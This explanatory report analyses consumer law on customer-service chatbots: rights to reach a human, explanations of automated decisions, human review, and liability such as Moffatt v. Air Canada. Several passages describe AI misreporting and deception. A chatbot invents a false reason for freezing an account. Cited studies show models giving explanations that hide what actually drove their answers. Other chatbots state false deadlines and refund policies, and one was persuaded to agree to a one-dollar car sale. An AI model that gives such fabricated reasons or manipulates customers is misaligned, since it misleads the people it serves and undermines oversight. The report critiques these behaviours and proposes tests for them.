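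Legislators have since tightened the second rule so that, from May 2022, businesses selling at a distance must give customers both a phone number and an email address before the sale. The law still doesn't specify who or what must answer. A chatbot that answers immediately makes contact quick, and a company could argue that it makes communication efficient too. That argument would be weak if the chatbot kept repeating the same useless answer, so the older duty might cover some doom loops even though its drafters weren't thinking of them.

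Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since June 19, 2026, goes further for financial services sold at a distance. Before a customer enters a contract, the company must explain the contract's main features and its possible effects on the customer. If the company uses online tools for this, such as a chatbot, the customer has a right to request and obtain human intervention in the same language as the pre-contract information. After the customer enters the contract, the right continues only "in justified cases".

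Someone opening a savings account online can insist on talking to a person if they don't understand when the bank can change the interest rate and its chatbot keeps quoting the terms. If the bank later withholds interest and the chatbot defends the decision, the customer would first have to show that theirs is a justified case. The right is therefore weaker in a dispute than before the sale, when the bank already has a commercial reason to answer. For other products with their own EU rules on explanations, such as mortgages, those rules apply instead. Above all, the right comes from an article about explaining contracts, which doesn't require the person the customer reaches to have any power over a disputed charge.

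The proposed Digital Fairness Act might help indirectly. None of the ten blacklisted designs in the leaked draft refers to human contact. The closest is the one on cancellation, which could apply to a chatbot that keeps redirecting customers who are trying to cancel. The general ban on manipulative interfaces could also apply if a company hid the route to a person so that customers would give up. Neither provision would fit well if a chatbot didn't mislead customers but failed to resolve their refund disputes.

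### Food delivery, Spain and Congress

California already had a narrower law, AB 578, enacted on October 6, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB578*, 2025). Since January 2026, it has required food-delivery platforms to let customers reach a person when an automated system can't resolve their problem. It also entitles customers to a full refund if an order never arrives or the wrong one does, so they don't depend entirely on the agent's goodwill. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, attributes this law and others like it to discomfort with "silent automation."

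Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025, covers large companies as well as providers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications. These companies may not offer only automated customer service, and customers can ask for a person. The companies must also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average, and generally resolve complaints within 15 working days. The law gave companies a year to adapt, so its main duties begin in late December 2026.

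The Keep Call Centers in America Act would give customers nationwide the right to be transferred, on request, to a human agent in the United States. Companies would have to disclose at the start of a conversation whether they were using AI and where their human agents were located. The bill's sponsors introduced it in both houses in 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 2027. In June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far.

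### The cost of answering

Businesses' main objection is cost. In a June letter, CalChamber warned that AB 1609 would add significant operational and compliance costs, raise prices for consumers and possibly reduce the quality of service.

An easy way to reach a human could raise staffing and refund costs for the invented company from the earlier discussion of deflection rates. Of its 1,000 contacts, the chatbot solved 350, a human took 400, and 250 customers gave up. If an easy exit led all 250 to ask for a person, agents would have 650 conversations instead of 400, an increase of 62.5%. At a hypothetical $6 each, the extra conversations would cost $1,500. If 100 of those customers also received the $20 refunds they were owed, the company would pay another $2,000.

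Only the first amount is a cost of providing service. The $2,000 belonged to the customers, so lawmakers shouldn't count it against the rule. The company has a better argument about the 350 people whose problems the chatbot could solve. If 100 of them asked for an agent right away, the company would spend $600 more without solving any additional problems, and people with harder problems would wait longer.

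A strict deadline adds to the expense because demand is uneven. To answer everyone within 15 minutes on the Monday after a holiday, a company might need agents who would have little to do on Thursday. The appointment option in the final law makes compliance much cheaper because the company can spread Monday's callers over the next business day, but customers then have to be free when the company calls.

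CalChamber also objected in its April letter that the mandate would put stress on employees and compromise service. AB 1609 limits waiting time but not the length of the conversation. Still, a manager with a growing queue and a legal deadline may tell agents to hurry. A company can avoid this by hiring more agents, but then the objection is again about cost.

### One rule for different services

InternetWorks, an industry group quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that one set of rules can't suit a free app, a paid subscription, a tool for businesses and an online marketplace. The enacted law addresses much of this objection by excluding free services and business lines. It also doesn't require companies to add phone support if they don't already provide it.

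The right to reach a human is still difficult to apply to online marketplaces. If a customer buys a lamp from an independent seller on a large website, the website must provide a human agent, but that agent may have to ask the seller why the lamp is late.

Differences in urgency are a bigger problem than differences in business model. Under AB 1609, someone locked out of a bank account the night before rent is due has the same right as someone asking about a late clothing order, and both can be given an appointment for the next business day. Apart from the pharmacy option, the law provides no faster access for people who could be seriously harmed by waiting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) singled out disputed transactions, debts, healthcare and legal rights as matters where being stuck with a chatbot is especially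 harmful. A law could set a shorter time limit for a few such categories and a longer one for everything else.

### Whether AI will do better than people

A more fundamental objection is that the law may protect an inferior service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in 2025 that AI customer support could already do everything a company's human agents could, and that "it does not make mistakes". Altman's company sells such systems, and his claim about mistakes was too strong, but chatbots have improved quickly since then. The Assembly committee accepted that they can handle large volumes of routine inquiries quickly and cheaply around the clock. The Reason Foundation would rather judge customer service by whether it resolves the problem, regardless of who or what provides it.

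The writer Cory Doctorow takes nearly the opposite view in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (2026). He argues that when a company replaces a person with AI, "you can safely assume", with few exceptions, that it doesn't care whether the task is done well. This claim is also too sweeping. A company may automate balance inquiries because customers prefer an instant answer. The claim is more persuasive for disputes, where a company can profit from poor service.

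The case for a right to a human holds whether chatbots or human agents turn out to be better, because nobody has to use the right. If chatbots become better, few customers will ask for a person, and companies will spend little on meeting the duty. A customer who thinks the chatbot has made a mistake will still want someone else to look at the problem, even if the chatbot is right more often than people are.

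The objection does expose a weakness in AB 1609. A company gets no credit for letting its chatbot issue refunds, even though this would help the refrigerator customer more than an appointment with someone who can't issue one. New York City's approach is more favorable to such a system, since the city would also consider whether the automated answers were useful, and a business that offers no way to reach a human could try to rebut the presumption against it.

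### Protecting call-center jobs

Critics can also call these laws job protection. A union sponsored AB 1609, and the California Legislature reported several labor unions' argument that, without proper safeguards, customer service chatbots could displace workers. The unions' interest doesn't make their complaints about chatbots false, and a rule can help both workers and customers. It is better to judge the duties by whether they make sense for customers alone.

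Most of AB 1609 passes that test. It doesn't require a company to keep a particular number of agents, and they may be contractors or work outside California, including abroad. A company whose chatbot satisfied nearly everyone could cut most of its customer service staff and still comply. The federal bill is easier to criticize on these grounds, because a right to an agent in the United States protects American jobs even when an agent elsewhere would have solved the problem.

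### A human without authority

On Wednesday, the customer in Fresno speaks to an agent about the refrigerator. The agent can see only the chatbot's refusal and has no permission to overrule it. The retailer has still complied with AB 1609, because the law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct customer service or support, and doesn't mention any power to decide.

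Most of the other rules have the same gap.

| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | What the customer gets | Must the person be able to change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | No |
| New York City's proposal | Open for comment until December 18 | A one-step route to a queue, or an alternative | Not specified |
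| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Applies since June 2026 | Human intervention, mainly before the contract | No |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | In force | Quick contact and efficient communication, not necessarily with a person | No |
| California's AB 578 | In force | A person when automation fails | No, but the law itself grants some refunds |
| Federal call-center bill | Not enacted | Transfer to a human agent in the United States | Not specified |

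New York City's records wouldn't reveal the problem either. Brinsa points out that they would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who entered a queue or received an alternative, but wouldn't show whether that person corrected the charge. A company could report excellent figures even if its agents only repeated the chatbot's refusals.

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this gap in *Memphis Light*, the case about Mrs. Craft's double utility bills. The Court thought the utility could readily have offered her a meeting with "a responsible employee empowered to resolve the dispute". A statute could apply the same standard to private companies. It could require the agent to have the authority to grant the remedy or to pass the case to a named person who has it, with a case number and a deadline for the answer. Companies would also have to record that person's decision.

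Businesses could reasonably object to giving every agent full authority. Fraudsters already try to talk agents into refunds, and two customers with the same problem might get different answers. With the option to pass cases on, a company could limit these risks by letting agents refund up to $100, for example, and sending larger claims to a smaller team with more training. The customer with the $600 refrigerator would wait longer, but the person who answered would have the authority to approve a refund.

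## The right to an explanation and to contest a decision

A person with authority can correct a mistake only if someone points it out, and customers can't do that unless they know what the company decided and why. European law gives people a right to an explanation and human review of some automated decisions. American law mostly limits such rights to credit, though California and Colorado will go further from January 2027.

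Suppose a bank customer sells a piano for 1,900 euros or dollars. The money arrives on a Friday, the bank's fraud software freezes the account, and the rent is due on Monday. A chatbot handles all the customer's questions. It refuses to reopen the account and, when asked why, replies that the customer recently changed their address.

The fraud software in this example gave the payment 40 points because the payer was new, 35 for the unusually large amount, and 10 for the change of address. It freezes any account that reaches 70 points, and this one reached 85. The chatbot has no access to the score. Its answer sounds right because the customer did move recently, but without those 10 points the score would have been 75 and the account would still be frozen. The customer may now spend the weekend sending proof of address when the receipt for the piano would have helped.

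### What Citron found in government software

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) examined computer systems that American agencies used to end Medicaid and food stamps, pursue parents for child support and keep passengers off planes. Colorado's benefits system prompted caseworkers to ask whether people seeking food stamps were "beggars", although neither state nor federal policy called for this. Programmers had in effect made a new rule without public debate. People the system refused couldn't tell whether it had used incorrect facts or an incorrect version of the law.

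Systems in California and Texas ended benefits without warning. Those in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step (an audit trail), so the agencies could not give proper reasons even when they sent a notice. Hearings were a weak remedy because hearing officers tend to assume that a computer is right, which is known as automation bias. The law disqualifies an officer for having a financial stake in a case, but not for this bias.

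An expert could show the officer where the program went wrong. Citron expected courts to refuse this under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, because the expert would cost more than one person's benefits are worth. She argued that this calculation is wrong for software, since a corrected program stays correct for everyone after that. The expert is worth paying for if

F < p × n × b

where F is the expert's fee, p the chance of finding an error, n the number of people the error would affect and b the average loss to each. Suppose the expert charges $50,000 and has a one-in-five chance of finding an error that would cost 1,000 people $400 each. The expected benefit is $80,000. A court that considered only the claimant's own $400 would never allow the expense.

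Her main remedies were audit trails, training for hearing officers about automation bias, and a requirement that officers explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She also wanted agencies to publish their source code and to test each system on hypothetical cases written by independent experts, both before launch and whenever the policy changed. Publishing code works well for software made of explicit rules, but it would explain little about a language model, whose behavior depends on billions of numbers learned in training. Testing works for both kinds of system. According to *The Automated Administrative State*, programmers put wrong rules into benefits systems more often by mistake or inattention than by malice, which is another reason to test for errors rather than look for bad intent.

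Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, applied these ideas to private companies that score people as borrowers, tenants or employees. They proposed letting regulators test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and giving people a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorize them. They also suggested letting people enter hypothetical changes to see how their score would respond. In the United States, these proposals would require legislation. The European Union has restricted automated decisions by companies since 1995, now under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

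### The frozen account under Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects.

The Court interprets "decision" broadly, and the freeze clearly qualifies. The chatbot's refusal is a separate decision about the customer if the bank lets the chatbot look at the piano receipt and reopen the account. A chatbot that can only read out the account's status is reporting the freeze. In either case, the reason the chatbot gives is not a decision, but the customer's right to information about automated decisions applies to it.

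A decision can count as "solely automated" even if an employee handled the case. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over alleged fraud because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Article 22 would still apply if an analyst at the bank clicked "approve" on every freeze, but probably not if the analyst checked the payer's history and the customer's past sales before freezing the account.

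The effect must also be serious enough. A freeze suspends the customer's contractual right to their money and may leave them unable to pay rent or buy food, so it should qualify. Holding a single payment for ten minutes while the customer confirms it by text message probably wouldn't qualify.

Article 22 allows automated decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes them, and when the person has explicitly consented. The bank would probably rely on its contract, arguing that payments move in seconds and no staff could check them all. That is a good argument for freezing the account on Friday afternoon, but it is much weaker by Monday, because someone could have looked at the account by then. The bank may therefore be able to justify an automatic freeze but not leaving it in place for a week. The GDPR's preamble also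 mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorize, but the bank would have to identify such a law, and that law must protect the customer's interests.

When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A chatbot can collect the receipt and the customer's account of the sale, but a human has to consider them. The reviewer must be able to change the decision, unlike the customer service agent under California's AB 1609. The review may still come too late for the customer, whose rent is due in three days. The GDPR requires companies to respond to such requests without undue delay and within a month, but allows up to two more months for complex cases.

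### Two rulings on scores and explanations

Companies often base decisions on a score that another company calculated. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German lender refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavorable score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it calculated the score. The agency explained its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

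The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants might be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would not owe them one and the lender might not know how the score was calculated. By the same reasoning, if our bank buys its fraud scores from a vendor and its staff almost always follow them, the vendor would be making automated decisions, even though a bank employee confirms each freeze. The Court did not define how strong the reliance must be. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so an obvious measure of reliance is how often staff depart from the score.

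*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated them a poor risk. Yet information the customer later obtained from the credit agency suggested that their credit was good. The Court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could show how different personal data would have changed the outcome, much as Citron and Pasquale had proposed for credit scores.

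The chatbot's answer about the address fails this test, because a customer with the same payment and an old address would also have lost access. "Unusual activity" would be true but too vague. A good explanation would be that the payment came from someone who had never paid the customer before, that it was far larger than usual, and that the account would have stayed open if only one of these had been true. The score would then have been 45 or 50.

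Banks reasonably worry that a fraudster could use such explanations to split a payment into smaller amounts. But under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret can't simply refuse to explain. It must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Money-laundering law restricts explanations more strictly because it forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them. That may prevent a full explanation, but the bank can still have someone look at the receipt.

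### Article 86 and the digital omnibus

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies even if a human made the final decision, which fills a gap in Article 22 of the GDPR. The decision must rest on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk. It must also significantly affect the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

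The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. The customer with the frozen account therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86. If the bank's AI had instead rated them a poor credit risk and an employee had relied on that rating to refuse a loan, the customer could ask for an explanation, but Article 86 would not give them a right to have anyone reconsider the refusal.

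In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing both sets of rules as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The part on the AI Act moved faster because legislators wanted to extend August 2026 deadlines (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on it on May 7, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Commission had proposed delaying the rules for listed high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is not in the chapter that the proposal would delay, but it depends on the high-risk list, so it is unclear how much borrowers can use it before then.

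The part on the GDPR is more contentious. The Commission wants to let companies rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision. This would help our bank on Monday, when the customer's best argument is that staff were available. EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. Business groups welcome the change as a clarification. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise circulated among national governments in early 2026 appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the current wording applies.

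### The reasons an American lender must give

The United States has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that lenders can't excuse themselves by saying their algorithm is too complex to explain.

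If the points in our example had come from a credit model, the lender would have to name the two factors that counted most, and naming only the change of address would be misleading. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is more demanding on this point. But the American notice has the advantage of either giving applicants the reasons or telling them how to request them, whereas many Europeans may not know that they can ask.

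These duties apply to credit, which doesn't include an ordinary checking account. If the bank also cut the limit on the customer's credit card, it would have to explain the cut but not the freeze. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies if the bank acted partly on a report from an outside agency, such as one that tracks banking history. The bank must then give the customer a notice that names the agency, and the customer can get a copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The bank doesn't have to explain in the notice what in the report led to the freeze.

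### California's and Colorado's rules

From January 1, 2027, California and Colorado will regulate automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Colorado's rules will also cover insurance and public benefits.

California's regulations, issued under its privacy law, apply only when technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to IAPP, they don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Covered companies must give notice before using the technology and, on request, explain how the technology processed the person's data and what it produced. They must also let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions.

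The customer needs an appeal of that kind but probably won't get one. California's privacy law exempts personal information subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers most of what a bank knows about its retail customers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) points out that Colorado's law applies to various data sets that California's rules exempt.

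Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 law required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law focuses on notices, records and individual rights.

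The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an automated output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a human makes the decision. After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role in it. The person can ask the company to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, have authority to override the decision, and "not default to the system output". This is one of the most precise definitions of human review in these laws, but the company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill also doesn't expressly require companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, as Regulation B requires of lenders.

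Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1. Under an interim draft of October 6, officials would presume that software had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the decision matched it. The company could rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", since a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software. That is true, and the same problem arises when agreement is used to measure reliance under *SCHUFA*. But only the company knows how its reviewers work, so it makes sense to require the company to provide the evidence.

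Crenshaw also opposes a draft rule that would give people the final score or prediction about them, because they could use it to work out how a model operates. The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay have asked for stronger rules. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft would have required companies, where possible, to suspend the adverse outcome during a review. A suspension would help someone with rent due more than any explanation would. It is also the riskiest option for a bank, because stolen money may be gone by the time the review ends.

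### Why fraud decisions escape most of the rules

Colorado's law would not help the customer either, because it excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". The law would cover the customer if the bank had restricted the account because software predicted the customer would be unprofitable. That would be a decision about access to a financial service, with no fraud involved.

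Colorado's law excludes routine "customer service triage" and "communication of decisions" that don't materially influence the outcome, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that only reports the freeze. A chatbot that can reopen accounts does more than communicate decisions, but the bank could still argue that the chatbot's refusals are part of fraud prevention.

| Rule | The freeze | The chatbot's refusal to reopen | The reason it gives |
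|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and the right to information | Covered if no human had a real say and the effect is significant | Covered if the chatbot has power to reopen the account | On request, the bank must explain how it actually used the customer's data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not covered, because fraud detection isn't on the high-risk list | Probably not covered | No duty to explain |
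| U.S. credit-refusal notices | Not covered, unless the bank also restricts credit | Not covered, unless the chatbot refuses credit | Specific and accurate reasons, for credit only |
| California's regulations | Probably exempt, as bank customer data | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Excluded if the purpose is fraud prevention | Excluded if the chatbot only communicates the decision, and perhaps even if it decides | A plain-language description, if the decision is covered |

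The fraud exclusions have a sensible purpose, since detailed explanations can teach criminals how to avoid detection. But they also remove the right to human review, even though a bank employee could examine the receipt without revealing how the bank's software works. Legislators could exempt fraud systems from detailed disclosure and still require a prompt human review. Colorado's law already has a separate provision that protects legally required fraud-prevention programs from disclosures that would compromise them.

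Fraud detection is also one of the areas where automation has failed most badly. Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Colorado's law covers public benefits, but an agency with a similar system could try to use the exclusion to avoid giving notice or a review.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

Nearly all these laws rely on a human to catch the software's mistakes. The evidence suggests that people often miss them, though how often depends heavily on the conditions of the review.

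In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. Some also followed the aid's wrong instructions when reliable instruments contradicted them. Bank analysts do different work from students in a simulator, but they also have to watch for rare errors by a system that is usually right.

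*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of real decisions, was more encouraging. It examined a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. Their other information about the family probably helped them notice when a score seemed wrong. The bank's reviewer would likewise do better with the receipt and the payment history than with a screen that shows only "85: high risk".

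The timing of a system's advice also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before forming their own judgment than after. A bank could therefore hide the score until the reviewer has recorded an initial judgment. Citron cites research in which people scrutinized a system's suggestions more closely after training on automation bias, and showed less bias when they had to explain how much they relied on the system.

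Despite all this, a well-trained reviewer may still find it safer to agree with the software. If the reviewer reopens the account and the payment turns out to be stolen, the bank loses 1,900 euros and can blame the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly keeps the account frozen, the customer bears most of the loss.

Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty software look legitimate. He would require agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it.

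Companies could test this fairly cheaply by giving reviewers some past cases in which the right answer is already known, and using the results to estimate how many errors they miss. The share of decisions that reviewers overturn isn't enough to judge them by, because a low share could mean either accurate software or passive reviewers. Suppose the bank's software freezes 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers reopen 20 of those 100. They have overturned 2% of all freezes, which might suggest that the software is accurate, but they have missed 80% of the errors. A bank normally can't calculate the second figure directly, because it doesn't know how many freezes are wrong.

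### Whether a chatbot's reason is the real one

The chatbot that gave the change of address as the reason for the freeze was not involved in the freeze. A language model without access to the fraud system's records can still produce a fluent explanation from details in the customer's file, and the customer has no way to tell that guess from the real reason.

In this case the remedy is fairly simple. The fraud software can record the main factors in its decision when it freezes the account, and the bank can restrict the chatbot to explaining those. If the record is missing or confidential, the chatbot should tell the customer that it can't give the reason and pass the case on. The bank would still have to check that the chatbot doesn't add other reasons when a customer keeps asking.

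The problem is harder if a language model made the decision, for example by reading the receipt and refusing to reopen the account. The model can then explain its own decision, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers checked 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

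Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are not reliably more candid. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer into questions and measured how often models that used a hint acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the researchers chose the hints to test candor, so these figures do not estimate how often a bank's chatbot would misstate its reasons. But they show that a detailed and sensible explanation is weak evidence of how a model decided.

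In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly assigned preferences, such as how much weight to give a home's ceiling height. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately, and further training improved their reports. The researchers could check the reports because they knew the true weights, but a bank usually has nothing comparable for checking its chatbot's explanation of a refusal.

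The bank can still test a stated reason by changing the fact it is based on and running the case again. If the chatbot said it refused because the receipt had no date, the bank can add a date and see whether the chatbot still refuses. Because the chatbot's answers can vary, the bank should run both versions many times and compare how often the chatbot refuses each one. If the missing date mattered, refusals should be much less common with the date added.

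The test can miss a real reason when either of two facts would have been enough for a refusal. If the receipt had neither a date nor a seller's name, and the chatbot rejects receipts that lack either, adding only the date would not change the decision. The bank would have to change the two facts separately and together. To run the test, the bank also needs the original conversation, the system prompt and the same version of the model, so it has to save them when the chatbot makes the decision. Colorado's law requires companies to keep records, which may include version identifiers, for three years, but only for decisions the law covers.

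## Liability for what a chatbot says, and enforcement

A company is usually liable for false statements that its chatbot makes about its own products and policies. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body. The law on liability for manipulation is much less developed. Most victims lose too little to sue, and customers cannot see how the chatbot treats anyone else.

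### A refund that the chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by completing a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip.

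Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the difference on November 17, well within the 90 days, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon but no refund.

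Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

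Rivers then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, and the chatbot's statement was untrue. The airline was careless because it had not taken reasonable steps to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, since nothing showed customers that one part of the site was more trustworthy than another. That reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full price.

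Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not file them, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of the real bereavement fare, so Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision produce damages of C$670.88, so two arithmetic errors cost Moffatt C$20.

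### How far the ruling reaches

The Moffatt decision does not bind any court. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level ruling that analysed the problem rather superficially, but expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. That seems right, because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the reasoning would have been the same whether the chatbot was a keyword system or a language model.

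Two German courts have since reached similar results. Weeks after the Canadian ruling, a regional court in Kiel held a business-information website responsible for a false report that its software had compiled about a company, even though no employee had been involved. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement that its chatbot, Grok, had posted about the campaign group Campact.

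In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a Georgia court ruled for the company after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. A warning such as "this assistant can make mistakes" would give other companies a better defence than Air Canada had, but it should carry less weight when a company's chatbot answers a question about that company's refund policy. Customers have no source more authoritative than the company to ask, and Rivers saw no reason why they should have to double-check one part of a website against another.

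*Moffatt* is also of little use to someone whom a chatbot manipulated with true statements. Negligent misrepresentation requires an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement. The student pressured by the electronics shop's chatbot could therefore sue over the false deadline, but probably not over the reminders of the theft.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

Under negligence and contract law, the deployer is the obvious defendant because it deals with the customer. A developer must also take reasonable care, but common-law courts are reluctant to make a business pay for purely financial loss to someone it never dealt with, so Moffatt would have had a weak claim against a software supplier. Developers are easier to sue over deaths and injuries. Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* describes suits in which parents and former users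 accuse OpenAI, which both develops and deploys ChatGPT, of failing to prevent suicidal thoughts.

A supplier may also be liable if it makes decisions on the deployer's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. By analogy, a vendor whose chatbot decides refund claims for a retailer is more exposed to liability than one that only licenses a model, though the court was interpreting employment law.

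Contract law can bind a deployer to what its chatbot offers. Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. But a buyer who knows that an offer is a mistake generally cannot hold the seller to it. A court would therefore be unlikely to enforce a deal like the one from December 2023, when a user persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Moffatt's case was different because a 90-day refund window sounded plausible.

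The deployer can then try to recover its loss from the developer, but whether it succeeds depends on their contract. Developers often cap their liability or disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of a model's answers. A small retailer can seldom negotiate these terms, so it may have to pay for faults that only the developer could have fixed.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from the developer without proving carelessness, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning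 after release.

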